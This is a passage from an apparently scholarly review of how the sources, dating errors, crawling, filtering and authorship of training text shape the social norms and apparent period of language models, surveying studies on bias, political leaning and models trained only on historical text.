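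Averages can also hide how uneven the damage is. Kocur (2026) hand-corrected a sample of passages from *Wieszcz-XIX*, a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The scanned text of the legible passages had fewer than 7 wrong characters per 1,000, but 45% of the sampled passages were too damaged to correct.

AI tools used to transcribe or correct old text can add modern content to it. Levine and colleagues found that newer AI-based transcription is more accurate but tends to insert modern facts. Langlais and colleagues corrected much of their old text with a model based on Llama 3, and they acknowledge that it may rewrite badly damaged pages instead of correcting them. A newspaper column dated 1890 may therefore be partly a modern model's guess at what the journalist meant.

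The out-of-copyright text was also filtered for harmful language, because norms have changed so much since it was written. That makes sense for a general-purpose corpus, but it removes some of the best evidence of what people in 1890 thought acceptable to print.

### Wrong dates

Dating errors can make text look older or newer than it is. Catalogs often date a series by its first volume, which can make later volumes look too old. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a later volume that mentions the republic of Czechoslovakia passed the 1913 filter for TypewriterCorpus. An earlier version of the model could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. New introductions and footnotes in old books cause the same problem.

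Translations are harder to catch, because the catalog may give the date of the original work. Kocur found 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s in a corpus that was supposed to stop at 1918. Text that was certainly from after 1918 made up only 0.04% of the corpus, and at most 0.38% if every doubtful case from that library was late. Searching the text for later years is also unreliable, because text-recognition software can misread dates, as it did in one encyclopedia where it read 1289 as 1989.

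Reprints cause the opposite error. Shadow library records often give only the date of the digital edition, so an 1890s novel may appear in the catalog as a book from 2015. In *MajinBook*, Mazières and Poibeau tried to fix this by matching the files to first publication dates on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. They matched about 540,000 English titles, but nearly two fifths of the works they collected from Goodreads had no first publication date.

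For social norms, leaked attitudes are a bigger worry than leaked facts. Luo and colleagues tested their models on 1,168 events from after 1913, and even by a lenient standard the models showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of them. But they showed knowledge of only about a fifth of the earlier events, so poor recall explains part of the low figure. A reprinted book with a modern introduction could also teach a model modern views about women or race without mentioning any later event, and Luo and colleagues say their tests might miss such leaks.

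### Whose writing survives?

Even a perfectly dated and transcribed archive would be a poor sample of the people alive at the time. It would include only people who could write and find a publisher, and whose books a library bought, kept and allowed somebody to scan. HathiTrust's collection, for example, favors the holdings of large research universities. The Polish corpus lacks the national library's newspapers because the library's text service was closed to Kocur in summer 2026. White, Christian and heterosexual authors dominate even the bestsellers that Madhusudan and colleagues collected, and men outnumber women, though by less in recent decades.

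*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, describes a dispute over who introduced Western education to India. In 1882 a British government commission credited Thomas Macaulay. In 1922 the Indian physician and nationalist Baman Das Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves, and that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's minute on the subject. Both texts survive, but colonial governments printed a great deal, and a model trained on the archive will lean towards whichever view fills more pages.

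*What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that models like these capture the structure of the surviving archives and do not simulate the minds or populations of the past. Its "validity ladder" separates claims about texts, discourse and populations.

If a model trained on text up to 1913 keeps answering that married women should not work for wages, the safest conclusion is that the surviving books in its corpus often take that view. To conclude that this was the usual way to discuss the question in public, a researcher would have to show that the corpus covers the range of publications people read at the time, including newspapers and pamphlets. The claim that most people agreed needs evidence from outside the archive, because many of the married women who did work for wages left no writing in it.

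Underwood and colleagues quote a group of behavioral scientists who expect models to reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings went into them. Even a model that did so would reflect only people who wrote. Underwood and colleagues themselves more modestly compare models' answers with passages from 187 texts of the period. They drew candidates at random from the Harvard books, then sought out writers the draw had missed, such as women, a formerly enslaved man, and authors published in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. They say the result is not a representative sample.

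For the decades with the most open text, researchers cannot check claims about public opinion against polls. Representative opinion polling began in the United States only in the mid-1930s, a few years after the point where the free archives begin to hold much less text. Researchers who study 1905 have hundreds of thousands of books but no surveys, while those who study 1955 have surveys but few openly available books.

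## Which platforms and groups wrote most of the text?

Far more people can publish on the web than ever got into print, but they are not a cross-section of the public either. A model can learn from someone's page only if the site's owner allows crawling, a crawler fetches the page, and filters keep it. Each step favors some writers over others.

### Who writes online

A small group can shape a corpus without writing much of it. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) cite 2016 figures showing that Reddit's users were 71% male and 59% aged 18 to 29, with more than twice as many liberals as conservatives. In an open copy of the GPT-2 collection, they found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The largest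 sources were British and American news outlets such as the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post. Reddit users, who were mostly young and male, had therefore selected the work of professional journalists. American newsrooms were also unrepresentative, since racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff.

Corpora made from whole crawls draw on a much wider range of sites. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues had annotators classify about 6,000 of the sites behind C4 and two newer corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and then estimated how much text each kind of site supplies.

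| Kind of site | Share of the 2,000 largest sites | Share of C4's text | Share of Dolma's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization or personal site | 13% | 49% | 46% |
| Blog | 4% | 23% | 20% |
| Online shop | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| News or periodical | 50% | 12% | 23% |
| Social media or forum | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| Encyclopedia or database | 11% | 4% | 5% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because a site can have several purposes. The estimates for text are rough, and the margin of error for forums in C4 is nearly as large as the estimate.

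Half of the largest sites are news sites, but about half of the text comes from the websites of organizations and individuals, and much of that text has little to do with norms. A model can't learn from a plumber's list of services whether it is rude to arrive late, but it might from an advice column or a forum argument. The people who influence a model's norms could therefore be a narrower group than the people who wrote its corpus, with a larger share of journalists, bloggers and forum users. This is a guess, because Longpre and colleagues did not count moral judgments.

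Server locations suggest that the writers are also heavily American. Dodge and colleagues located the servers for 175,000 of C4's addresses and found 51.3% of them in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages, there were 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria, although these countries each have tens of millions of English speakers. Server locations exaggerate the imbalance, since a newspaper in Lagos may rent space in an American data center, but Nigerian writers would still be scarce after a large correction. Norms change at different times in different countries, so a corpus like this could be reasonably up to date about American opinion but far behind or ahead of opinion in Nigeria.

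### How much of each site the crawler takes

The 40% or so of domains that form Common Crawl's permanent core have an advantage over the rest. Paris and colleagues estimate that the crawler fetches about 78% of the others each time. The core's share of the domains in a single crawl is therefore

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.78) ≈ 46%

The advantage in any one crawl is modest, but a developer who combines dozens of crawls receives the core sites every time.

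The mix of text in a crawl also depends on how many pages the crawler takes from each site. Ostendorff, of the Common Crawl Foundation, studied this in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), using 5.7 million hosts in a crawl from early 2024. (A host is a single web address such as news.example.com, and a large site may have several.) For each host, Ostendorff compared the share of known pages that the crawler had fetched with the share of fetched pages that passed a filter for training text. The correlation was −0.08, so the crawler was not fetching a larger share of pages from the hosts with the most useful text for developers.

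Ostendorff estimated how many useful pages the crawler missed by multiplying each host's number of unfetched pages by the pass rate of its fetched ones. The total was 58 million, half of them on hosts where the crawler had fetched less than a fifth of the known pages. British sites with .uk addresses made up 6% of the hosts but 23% of the missing pages. News publishers and scholarly archives were prominent among the sites Ostendorff could classify by keywords, but about four fifths of the missing material remained unclassified. The estimate also assumes that unfetched pages resemble fetched ones.

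Size is a likely reason, since a dentist's 12-page website is easy to copy in full, while a regional newspaper may have hundreds of thousands of articles. Crawls therefore underrepresent professional writing even before anyone filters them or refuses access. It is unclear whether this makes the corpus older or newer, because Ostendorff did not date the missing pages. If the crawler mostly follows links from front pages, it will tend to miss old articles, and the news it collects will be more recent than the newspaper's full archive.

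### What the filters keep

C4's makers filtered out pages using a list of obscenities originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. The list removed about 30 million pages. Dodge and colleagues examined a sample of them and found that only 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

To find out whose writing C4's blocklist removed, researchers used software that recognizes varieties of English, trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. After filtering, 97.8% of C4 was in White-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English.

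The blocklist explains little of the final imbalance. Based on the removal rate, African American English made up only about 0.1% of the documents before the blocklist was applied, so most of the shortage arose earlier. Part of it comes from the measurement, which categorizes dialects and not authors, so a Black journalist who writes standard newspaper English will usually count as White-aligned.

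The blocklist also affected text *about* minorities. Dodge and colleagues found that pages mentioning a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages mentioning any other identity they checked. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. This loss is unfortunate for a model of social norms because American opinion on same-sex marriage changed within about two decades, and the blocklist removed some of the writing in which people argued about it.

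Many developers also use a quality filter, software that scores pages by how closely they resemble text the developer considers good. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, which learned to distinguish random web pages from books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 newspapers at American high schools, whose neighborhoods they could look up in the census.

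The filter scored articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas higher, but the individual effects were small. A school's average score was about one percentage point higher where homes were worth twice as much, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the social factors together explained 14% of the differences between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter also scored reliable news sites no higher than unreliable ones.

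Opinion pieces that used words like "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. This is one of the smaller results, but it may matter more for norms than the effect of wealth, because people often use those words to express norms, as in "I would never ask a guest to pay" or "you should call first". If the filter treats adult writing as it treats school newspapers, it will remove some everyday judgments and keep more of the edited prose in which journalists describe them.

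More recent filters use different standards of quality. Ostendorff ran a dozen of them on the same 462,494 pages, including those behind the DCLM and Nemotron corpora. The scores from DCLM's filter and Nemotron's main quality filter had a correlation of −0.46, so pages that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. DCLM's filter scored the typical non-English site far higher than the typical English one, while Nemotron's did the reverse. The comparison covers languages, not dialects or social groups, but it shows the risk of assuming that the filtering for a 2026 model favors the same kinds of text as the filtering for GPT-3 or C4.

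### Which sites refuse crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. The file has no legal force of its own, but Common Crawl respects it. Longpre and colleagues used the Internet Archive's saved copies to trace these files for about 14,000 sites from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted if its site completely shut out at least one of the main AI developers or web archives.

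In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma came from sites that restricted AI crawlers. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%, and among the largest sites it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. News sites accounted for much of the change. Nearly 45% of the news text from the largest sites was restricted, compared with 3% a year earlier. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced named crawlers for AI training, which site owners could block specifically.

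The 45% overstates what any single crawler lost. On the largest sites in C4, site owners barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text and Common Crawl's from 13.3%. Some owners also wrote the wrong name in the file and blocked a crawler that did not exist. These figures cover only the first year of mass refusals, which were still increasing when the audit ended.

An owner's refusal applies only to later crawling, and earlier copies stay in the archive. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) gives some evidence. In a dataset of images and captions built from Common Crawl, 353,000 of the robots.txt files mentioned Common Crawl's crawler. Since the crawler follows such files, many owners probably added the instruction after it had copied their pages.

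If a newspaper put 1,000 articles online every year from 2010 and refused all crawlers from the start of 2024, a developer who combined old and new crawls at the end of 2026 would have 14,000 of its articles, 14% of them from the last five years. Without the refusal, the developer would have 17,000 articles, 29% of them from the last five years. A developer who used only a 2026 crawl would have none of the paper's articles. Refusals therefore make the news in a corpus older mainly when developers reuse earlier crawls, which most of them do.

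So refusals probably remove recent professional writing more than anything else, as Longpre and colleagues also expect. But they measured which sites refuse crawlers, not the dates of the lost articles. Some developers may ignore the files that sites use to refuse crawlers (several have been accused of this), and a publisher can block crawlers while selling its articles directly to a developer. In both cases, open corpora and the companies that depend on them lose the articles.

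Losing particular outlets could change the attitudes in training text as well as its dates. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Words near "Jewish" were positive 7.5 percentage points more often than words near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles.

### How a skew between groups becomes a skew in time

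When younger and older people disagree about a norm, the age of the writers can make text look newer or older than it is. Take two equally large age groups whose approval of some conduct has risen, with invented figures:

| Year | Younger people | Older people | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 2024 | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Suppose one corpus comes from a forum that only younger people used in 2012, and another from a site that only older people used in 2024. Approval of some practice is 60% in both. If approval in the whole population rose steadily, it passed 60% in about 2019. Dating the corpora by their opinions would therefore place both in about 2019, seven years too late for the first and five years too early for the second. An effective date estimated from a model's opinions has the same weakness, because those opinions depend on who wrote the training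 text as well as when they wrote it.

A platform's users also change over time. Its busiest years produce the most text, written by whoever was using it then. The Reddit users who were 18 to 29 in 2016 are now 28 to 39. If young people have since moved to apps that crawlers can't read, a corpus's newest text from people in their twenties may be ten years old. The corpus would then contain plenty of text by young people but be out of date about what young people think now.

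### Do models agree with older people?

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that models agreed more with younger people than with older people, the reverse of what we might expect if old text simply made models old-fashioned. The researchers gave 11 models 400 rules of thumb, such as "It's good to work at home", and asked what portion of people would agree with each. The five choices ran from under 1% to over 90%. A group of 100 Americans had already answered the same question, with 50 of them rating each rule. The researchers numbered the choices from 0 to 4, took the most common answer in each demographic group, and measured how far each model's answer was from it.

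Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000. The other three, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, were closest to people earning under $30,000, so the income pattern is less consistent than the age pattern. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children.

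The sample is very small for conclusions of this kind. Only 11 of the 100 people were over 50, so a typical rule had answers from five or six of them, and one person changing their mind could change the most common answer. The ranking of groups also doesn't show how far ahead the youngest group was. And the question was about what other people think, so a model could agree with 25-year-olds about how common a view is without sharing their own views.

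As in Arbel's trials, the human answers were older than the models. The young people answered between November 2019 and May 2020, and the models answered in August 2024, so a model that reflected the norms of early 2020 could have matched the young people's answers perfectly.

An older study separates the influence of the corpus from that of later training. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared each model's distribution of answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The base models were closest to people with low incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic background. OpenAI's post-trained models had moved towards liberal, well-educated and well-paid people.

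The shift is small. OpenAI's base model ada scored 0.833 for similarity to people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 for similarity to those earning over $100,000. For text-davinci-003, a post-trained model, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708. It was less like both groups, partly because it put nearly all its probability on one answer to questions that divide people. Santurkar and colleagues note that its leanings resemble those of the people OpenAI had reported hiring to rate answers for an earlier model, almost none of whom were over 65. All the models that Galarnyk and colleagues tested had been through post-training, so their closeness to the young may come from raters rather than the corpus.

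Every model, including the base models, matched people over 65 poorly. That counts against the simplest version of the idea that models are old-fashioned, but old text isn't necessarily written by old people. Someone who wrote a blog post at 30 in 2006 is 50 now and may have changed their mind. A model trained on many such posts could reflect what young adults thought in 2006, which may not be what people of any age think today. Agreement with one age group in one survey can't rule that out.

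### Political content in the data and in the models

The studies so far examine either the corpus or the model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured both in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using models whose training data is public. They sampled documents from four pretraining corpora and had language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones, and the real ratio may be higher, because the labeling models missed more of the left-leaning articles than the right-leaning ones in a trial on news articles.

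They then compared positions on eight policy issues, such as restricting migration and expanding the welfare state. For the data, the score on each issue was

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

To measure the models' positions, researchers took 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, reworded them in many ways, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement. The average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.88.

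That average covers seven pairings, three of which involve post-training data. The four pairings with pretraining data average 0.84. One of them, the Pythia model and the Pile, had a correlation of 0.66 with a margin of error that includes zero, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers.

We would expect a high correlation if models absorb the opinions in their training text, but it could arise in other ways. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue. The positions in the four corpora are also nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model would therefore probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it wasn't trained on, so the result cannot show that training on its own corpus caused the correlation. Language models also labeled the documents, which could raise the correlation if they lean the same way as the models being tested, although their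 labels agreed fairly well with human ones. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause.

They did not date the documents either. The surplus of left-leaning text could come from who wrote online, when they wrote, or both. To tell these apart, and to find out whether the text is responsible at all, researchers have to change a model's training text and keep everything else the same.

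## Does text from a period give a model that period's norms?

Several groups have run this kind of experiment with text from different dates. The best designs further train copies of one existing model on text from different periods, then ask all the copies the same questions. A consistent difference between the copies should then come from the text. Models trained from scratch on old text have learned far more from a period's text, but they are weaker evidence about cause because their developers have not compared their attitudes with those of a matching modern model.

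### Seven decades of bestsellers

Madhusudan and colleagues collected their 593 bestselling novels for an experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned seven copies each of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro, training each copy on the novels of one decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They gave every copy 21 unfinished sentences, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and collected 50 endings for each. GPT-4 sorted the endings by the sex, race or religion of the person described. The researchers avoided direct questions about bias, which post-trained models tend to detect and answer cautiously.

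The main results all come from Llama 3. In the sentence about the CEO, the 1950s copy described a woman in 8% of its endings and the 2010s copy in 22%. In a sentence about a newly engaged female friend, the 1980s copy never paired her with a woman, while the 2000s copy did so 10% of the time. The share of endings that blamed a Muslim for defacing a public monument rose from 26% in the 1990s copy to 38% in the 2000s copy. Madhusudan and colleagues link these changes to third-wave feminism, the growing acceptance of gay relationships and the aftermath of September 11.

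Each of those figures is based on only 50 endings, all from one model completing one sentence. The rise from 8% to 22% is from 4 endings to 11, and same-sex engagements rose by five endings. The paper reports statistical tests of whether one answer was more common than another (men than women, for example), but not of whether the decades differ. Madhusudan and colleagues also describe only one copy of each model per decade, so it is unclear how much two copies trained on the same novels would have differed.

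Their results for the other sentences and models are much less clear-cut. In this selection, the first figure in each pair is for the 1950s copy and the second is for the 2010s copy.

| Ending | Llama 3 | Gemini | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO is a woman | 8% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 14% → 30% |
| A woman looks after the house | 50% → 18% | 34% → 16% | 32% → 28% |
| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2% → 12% | 2% → 10% | 16% → 22% |
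| A man is engaged to a man | 2% → 22% | 6% → 10% | 2% → 34% |
| A female coworker's partner is a woman | 74% → 74% | 50% → 40% | 50% → 72% |
| A Muslim defaced the monument | 22% → 48% | 22% → 32% | 38% → 42% |
| The volunteers giving out food are Muslim | 16% → 42% | 48% → 36% | 18% → 50% |
| The brilliant mathematician is Black | 28% → 6% | 20% → 34% | 14% → 10% |

The engagement results are the most reliable. Same-sex couples became more common for both sexes in all three models. Across the models, they made up 15 of 300 endings from the 1950s copies and 55 of 300 from the 2010s copies, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Results for the housework sentence also moved in the expected direction in every model, though only slightly in Mixtral.

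Other rows are hard to connect with the novels. Bestsellers of the 1950s probably did not teach Llama 3 that a brilliant mathematician is more likely to be Black (28%) than white (20%). The same copy of Llama 3 gave a female coworker a female partner in 74% of its endings, presumably because it kept the modern sense of "partner" from its original training. That answer did not change across seventy years of fiction, although the answer to a similar sentence about getting engaged did. Testing only one of the two wordings would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

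The link with September 11 is also weaker than the headline suggests. Llama 3's figure for the 2000s (38%) is barely above those for the 1980s (36%) and the 1960s (34%), and Mixtral's fell in the 2000s, from 44% to 36%. The results for a sentence about credit card fraud fit the theory better, with the share of Muslim culprits rising from 42% to 72% in Llama 3 and from 38% to 54% in Mixtral. But for two of the three models, the 2010s copies also made the volunteers who give out food Muslim far more often than the 1950s copies did. Part of the trend may therefore be that recent novels mention Islam more often, in both good and bad contexts.

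GPT-4's sorting adds some noise. It disagreed with human labels in 4 of 50 trial cases. At that rate it would missort 4 endings in 50, and the 1950s copy of Llama 3 produced 4 female CEOs in total. Such errors would probably affect every decade about equally, so they are more likely to blur a trend than to create one.

The use of fiction is a more serious limit. A novel's publication date is a poor guide to when its story happens. The 1970s set includes Gore Vidal's *1876*, and the 2010s set includes Stephen King's *11/22/63*, whose hero travels back to 1958. One Gemini copy trained on the 1980s novels assigned the housework to a team of robots. Novelists also describe conduct that they and their readers condemn. The test sentences measure who a model predicts will fill a role, which is at best a descriptive norm. They don't cover whether a woman should run a company or whether two women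 should be allowed to marry.

### Before and after January 2017

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that came closer to testing what models approve of. It used the political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements, including one that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The answers give a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

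The researchers collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both Reddit and the news, making six corpora of about the same size. They then trained separate copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on each corpus. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they had it complete a sentence with whether it agreed with each statement. GPT-2 wrote free responses, which separate software classified as agreeing or disagreeing.

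The political leaning of the text affected the scores, though most shifts were small. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, or from mildly conservative to mildly liberal. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Further training with more text or more passes over it did not push the model steadily towards the extremes.

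To test the effect of time, Feng and colleagues split each corpus at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, and trained separate copies on the earlier and later text. In most cases, the copy trained on later text was further from the political center. They take this as a sign that the models had picked up the period's growing polarization.

Two results went against the trend. RoBERTa moved to the left on economics when trained on right-leaning Reddit posts from after the inauguration, and GPT-2 did the same with right-leaning news. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up anti-establishment feeling on the right, the kind that led some Bernie Sanders supporters to vote for Trump. That may be true, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

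If left-leaning text from after 2017 generally makes a model more liberal and right-leaning text from the same years generally makes it more conservative, the effect of replacing old text with new text on a model's norms depends on whose new text the developer adds. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the date from the effects of other changes over the same period, such as who was posting in each forum and what they were arguing about.

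RoBERTa and GPT-2 both date from 2019, and their original training text came from before and after the 2017 divide, so all the copies had already learned from both periods. Both models are very small by current standards and had none of the post-training that chatbots go through. The result is best read as early evidence that the period of a text can influence a base model's stated opinions, usually by a modest amount.

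Feng and colleagues also found that models in BERT's family, which includes RoBERTa, were more socially conservative than those in the GPT family. They suggest the cause could be BERT's heavy reliance on BookCorpus, because older books are more conservative than the web. But BookCorpus consists of self-published e-books, most of them recent. The two families also differ in design and training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of old text.

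### Two years of posts on X

*Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados, 2024) uses much shorter time steps. It tests a series of RoBERTa models, dated March 2020 to September 2022, that another team had updated every three months with new posts from Twitter (now X). Each update built on earlier training, so the last model had learned from posts from 2020 as well as 2022.

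The tests were CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two standard collections containing pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they fit a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 indicates no overall preference and higher scores indicate a stronger preference for stereotypes.

Overall scores hardly moved over the two and a half years, averaging 45.9 on CrowS-Pairs and 57.2 on StereoSet, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.1 points. Some categories varied more. The religion score on StereoSet rose from 51 to 63, and the race score on CrowS-Pairs had a standard deviation of 5.8. But the two tests gave opposite directions for several biases. On average, the models leaned towards religious stereotypes on StereoSet and away from them on CrowS-Pairs, so a rise on one test alone is not a reliable sign of changing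 attitudes on X.

Zhou and colleagues also examined the posts themselves, which most such studies neglect. They used software to classify posts as positive or negative, then measured how often posts with common male or female first names were negative. This rate had a standard deviation between quarters of 2.03 points for female names and 0.84 for male names. Across five random samples from a single quarter, the standard deviation was only 0.16 and 0.19. The text had therefore changed more than chance would explain, even though the models' overall scores stayed almost flat.

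It is less clear whether the models followed the text. Between December 2021 and March 2022, negative posts about old people became more common and the models' age bias rose. For race, the models' scores and the tone of the posts changed in different ways.

We would expect little change over two years, since few stereotypes disappear that quickly. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on models trained on American texts published between 1810 and 2000. Over that period, the overall StereoSet score had a standard deviation of 1.11 points, almost the same as the 1.09 for the X models. On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviation was 3.59, compared with 1.41 for the X models.

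American stereotypes surely changed more between 1810 and 2000 than between 2020 and 2022. If StereoSet's overall score doesn't reflect that difference, its stability in the X models is weak evidence that attitudes on X were stable. The score likely misses the difference in part because all these models began as RoBERTa and kept much of its modern training. The tests themselves may also contribute. Kocur decided against using CrowS-Pairs on historical Polish models because it describes present-day stereotypes in present-day language.

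### Models trained only on old text

Training a model from scratch avoids starting from one already trained on modern text. But the builders of historical models have mostly tested their models' knowledge and said much less about the norms reflected in the models' output.

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM, the 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on TypewriterCorpus, on its knowledge of dated events and on standard reasoning tests. One of their tests, HellaSwag, comes fairly close to measuring descriptive norms. In it, a model is given the start of an everyday scene and chooses the most plausible of four continuations. Luo and colleagues took scenes that did not depend on modern life, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of them as if they took place before 1800.

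TypewriterLM chose correctly in 36% of the scenes in modern wording and 40% of those rewritten for an older period. After the rewriting, two modern models did worse, with GPT-2 XL falling from 48% to 41% and Qwen3-4B from 66% to 54%. So a model trained on old text fits the language of an older period better, and perhaps its daily routines. But a modern model wrote the older versions, and choosing correctly in a scene about baking biscuits at a hearth is weak evidence that a model has learned what people of the period thought of divorce.

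Luo and colleagues took more care than most to keep modern values out of their model's post-training. Every word of the example answers had to come from a historical passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this", though modern language models helped write or select the questions. Luo and colleagues warn that the model could produce offensive content, but they did not measure the attitudes it expresses.

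Levine and colleagues came closest to the ideal experiment. Alongside their 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, they trained a "modern twin" on text from FineWeb, using the same design and amount of computing. Any difference between the two should come from the training text. But they compared such pairs of models only on knowledge, numeracy, language understanding and Python programming, not on values. They do warn that talkie reflects the culture of its texts and may offend users.

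The conversational version of talkie would be a poor subject for such a comparison anyway, because any opinion it gives could come from the old corpus, the etiquette manuals used in its later training, or Claude. Levine and colleagues first trained it to converse on questions and answers drawn from sources such as cookbooks and etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its responses and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that using Claude gave it some modern habits, and an earlier, smaller version spoke in lists after training.

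A historian who tried talkie before its release describes informal tests of it in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. The historian asked talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860, although its training text runs to the end of 1930. One answer named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. When asked 70 times about its age, work and home, talkie nearly always described itself as a man, often as a physician or journalist and surprisingly often as a Londoner.

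A model's apparent date can be 70 years away from its knowledge cutoff. The historian suspects that the etiquette manuals shifted the conversational version towards the Victorian era, since the base model has learned a good deal about the 1920s. But the year a model names is not the effective date of its norms, and the historian did not ask the base model the same questions.

Ranke-4B is a family of models with four billion parameters and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Its developers, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, make the strongest claim about norms. They say in *History LLMs* that models like theirs reproduce a period's beliefs and normative judgments more reliably than modern models given historical instructions, but they provide no figures for this. The family would be well suited to a test, because researchers could ask every version the same question about, say, divorce or votes for women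 and see whether the answers change with the cutoff.

### Prejudice in the Polish models

Wieszcz-XIX provides the clearest measurement of prejudice in a historical model. Kocur trained three small models from scratch on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and prompted the two larger ones with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from newspapers of the time. The middle model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office, a stock figure of antisemitic writing. The largest model imitated a demographic report with invented statistics, which put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province with a stated total of only 82,000 Jews.

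These two passages are anecdotes. They show that the models can produce the period's antisemitism when the prompt raises the subject, but not how often they do so with other prompts. When Kocur began with a neutral phrase about news from Warsaw, the largest model wrote a birth notice.

Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 openings from documents that did not name any national, ethnic or religious group. Software found that 320 of the continuations, about 12%, mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these in random order, without seeing which words had triggered the software, and judged 3 to be prejudiced.

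If those 32 are typical, about 1.2% of all the continuations contained prejudice that this method could detect. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%. The screening also covered only the historical models, so it can't show whether their rate is higher than a modern Polish model's.

Kocur also had five modern language models judge 301 continuations from an earlier version of the screening. All five used the same written criterion for prejudice, but the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. A spread that wide is a serious problem for studies that ask a single model to judge attitudes. Madhusudan and colleagues gave GPT-4 an easier task, since it only had to identify who was in a sentence, not judge whether the sentence was prejudiced.

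### How much period text does it take?

In the experiment with novels, the last stage of training used only novels from one decade, but these were a tiny fraction of all the text the model had learned from. Madhusudan and colleagues report more than 7,772 passages of about 8,000 tokens for each decade, or roughly 62 million tokens. With 64 novels from the 1950s, that would be almost a million tokens per novel, so the figure probably covers all seven decades. If so, each copy of the model learned from about 9 million tokens in this stage, less than a millionth of the 15 trillion that Meta had used to train Llama 3.

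That was enough to change how often the models described two women or two men getting engaged. But Llama 3's answers about partners show that it did not adopt the norms of the 1950s. The amount of period text therefore seems to matter less than the point in training at which the model learns from it and whether other text contradicts it. This fits Longpre and colleagues' findings on the dates of fine-tuning and pretraining text.

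Old text in a mixed corpus has neither advantage. It arrives along with far more recent text, and later training comes on top. Its influence also depends on the prompt, which the weighted average from the beginning left out. A formula that allows for this is

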